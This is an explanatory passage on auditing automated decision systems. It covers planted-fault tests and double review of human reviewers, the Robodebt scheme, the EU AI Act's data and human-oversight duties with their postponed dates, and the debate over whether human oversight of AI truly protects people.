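An auditor can find more faults by sampling heavily where they are likely. The software in the example released 11,300 records with at least one filled-in value. If half of the 100 missed faults are in that group, a sample of 1,000 from it would contain about four, compared with one in a sample of the same size from all unflagged records. The auditor must still sample the remaining records, estimate the faults in each group separately, and add the estimates. The auditor also needs better evidence than the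 original record, because an invented income of 2,400 will look as plausible in the audit as it did in the first check.

Some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) calls this the selective labels problem and proposes giving people AI recommendations in randomly selected cases. Comparing their decisions with and without the recommendations can show whether the advice helps.

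### Checks on the reviewers

An organisation can audit unflagged records to test the rules that select exceptions, and use **planted faults** to test the reviewers. It copies some sound records, inserts known errors and puts the copies in the queue without telling the reviewers which they are. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, their catch rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 56 to 81 per cent. If the rules flag 90 per cent of faults, the rules and reviewers together catch 63 per cent.

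The mammogram experiment used this method, with 12 planted suggestions. The method measures only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. The organisation must also remove the copies before anybody acts on them. Some of the planted faults should be plausible filled-in values, because a test with only blanks and 9999s would overstate how well reviewers catch faults.

**Double review** gives each record to two people who work separately. It can also provide an estimate of what both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 60 faults, the second finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 40 of the first reviewer's 60, or two thirds. If that is also the second reviewer's catch rate for all faults, the total is

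60 × 50 / 40 = 75

Together the two reviewers found 70 faults, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that each reviewer is no more likely to find a fault the other found than one the other missed. That assumption fails for a filled-in value that neither can distinguish from a real one, so the true number missed will often be higher. It also fails if the second reviewer sees the first one's decision.

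**Returning corrections to the source** stops the same fault from coming back. In Robodebt, tribunal members set aside individual debts because income averages alone couldn't prove them. The department complied in each case but kept using averages for everyone else. These decisions were unpublished, which made them easier to ignore. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant rulings and a body with power to audit automated decisions. When reviewers of an ordinary exception report keep finding the same placeholder code, the equivalent is to correct the clinic's form or the branch's software.

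### What European law will require

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data used to train, validate and test systems classed as high-risk, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The article doesn't require every live record to be complete. Under a separate provision, organisations that use a system must ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

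The European Commission's *Article 14* page, on human oversight, lists what the system must enable overseers to do, including detecting anomalies and remaining aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest requirement, and nothing in the experiments above suggests that it is enough to prevent the bias.

The Act requires double review only for certain biometric identifications. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that nobody may act on one until two people have confirmed it separately, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses. Merely countersigning the first person's decision doesn't satisfy the rule.

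These duties don't apply yet. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices

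A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt from the duties unless its design later changes significantly, but a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems will still have to ensure that the people overseeing them are competent.

### Protection or false assurance?

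Human reviewers can get evidence that a model lacks. A compliance officer can call an employer, and a doctor may know why a dangerous combination of drugs is acceptable for one patient. A named reviewer also gives the person affected someone to contact. After the department removed most of that contact, Robodebt's recipients had little chance of understanding their debts, let alone correcting them.

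Critics reply that a reviewer's presence can make a bad system look safe. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes researcher Johannes Walter as saying that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no evidence human oversight works. It also warns of "moral crumple zones", in which a person with little control over a system takes the blame for its failure.

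Some evidence suggests that human reviewers can catch software errors. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions in nearly half of cases, and auditors judged most of the sampled overrides in American primary care appropriate. But those reviewers had an image or a patient's history to compare with the software's output. A reviewer who sees only a filled-in income and a recommendation has nothing to check them against, and will mostly approve the recommendation.

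The same essay favours a proposal by the scholar Ben Green to shift the emphasis from individual overseers to institutions. Regulators would then need a way to judge whether an organisation's oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that effective oversight is harder to test than documentation or accuracy, which a regulator can compare with fixed standards. Regulators could examine catch rates on planted faults and miss rates from audits, but someone would still have to decide how many missed faults are acceptable.
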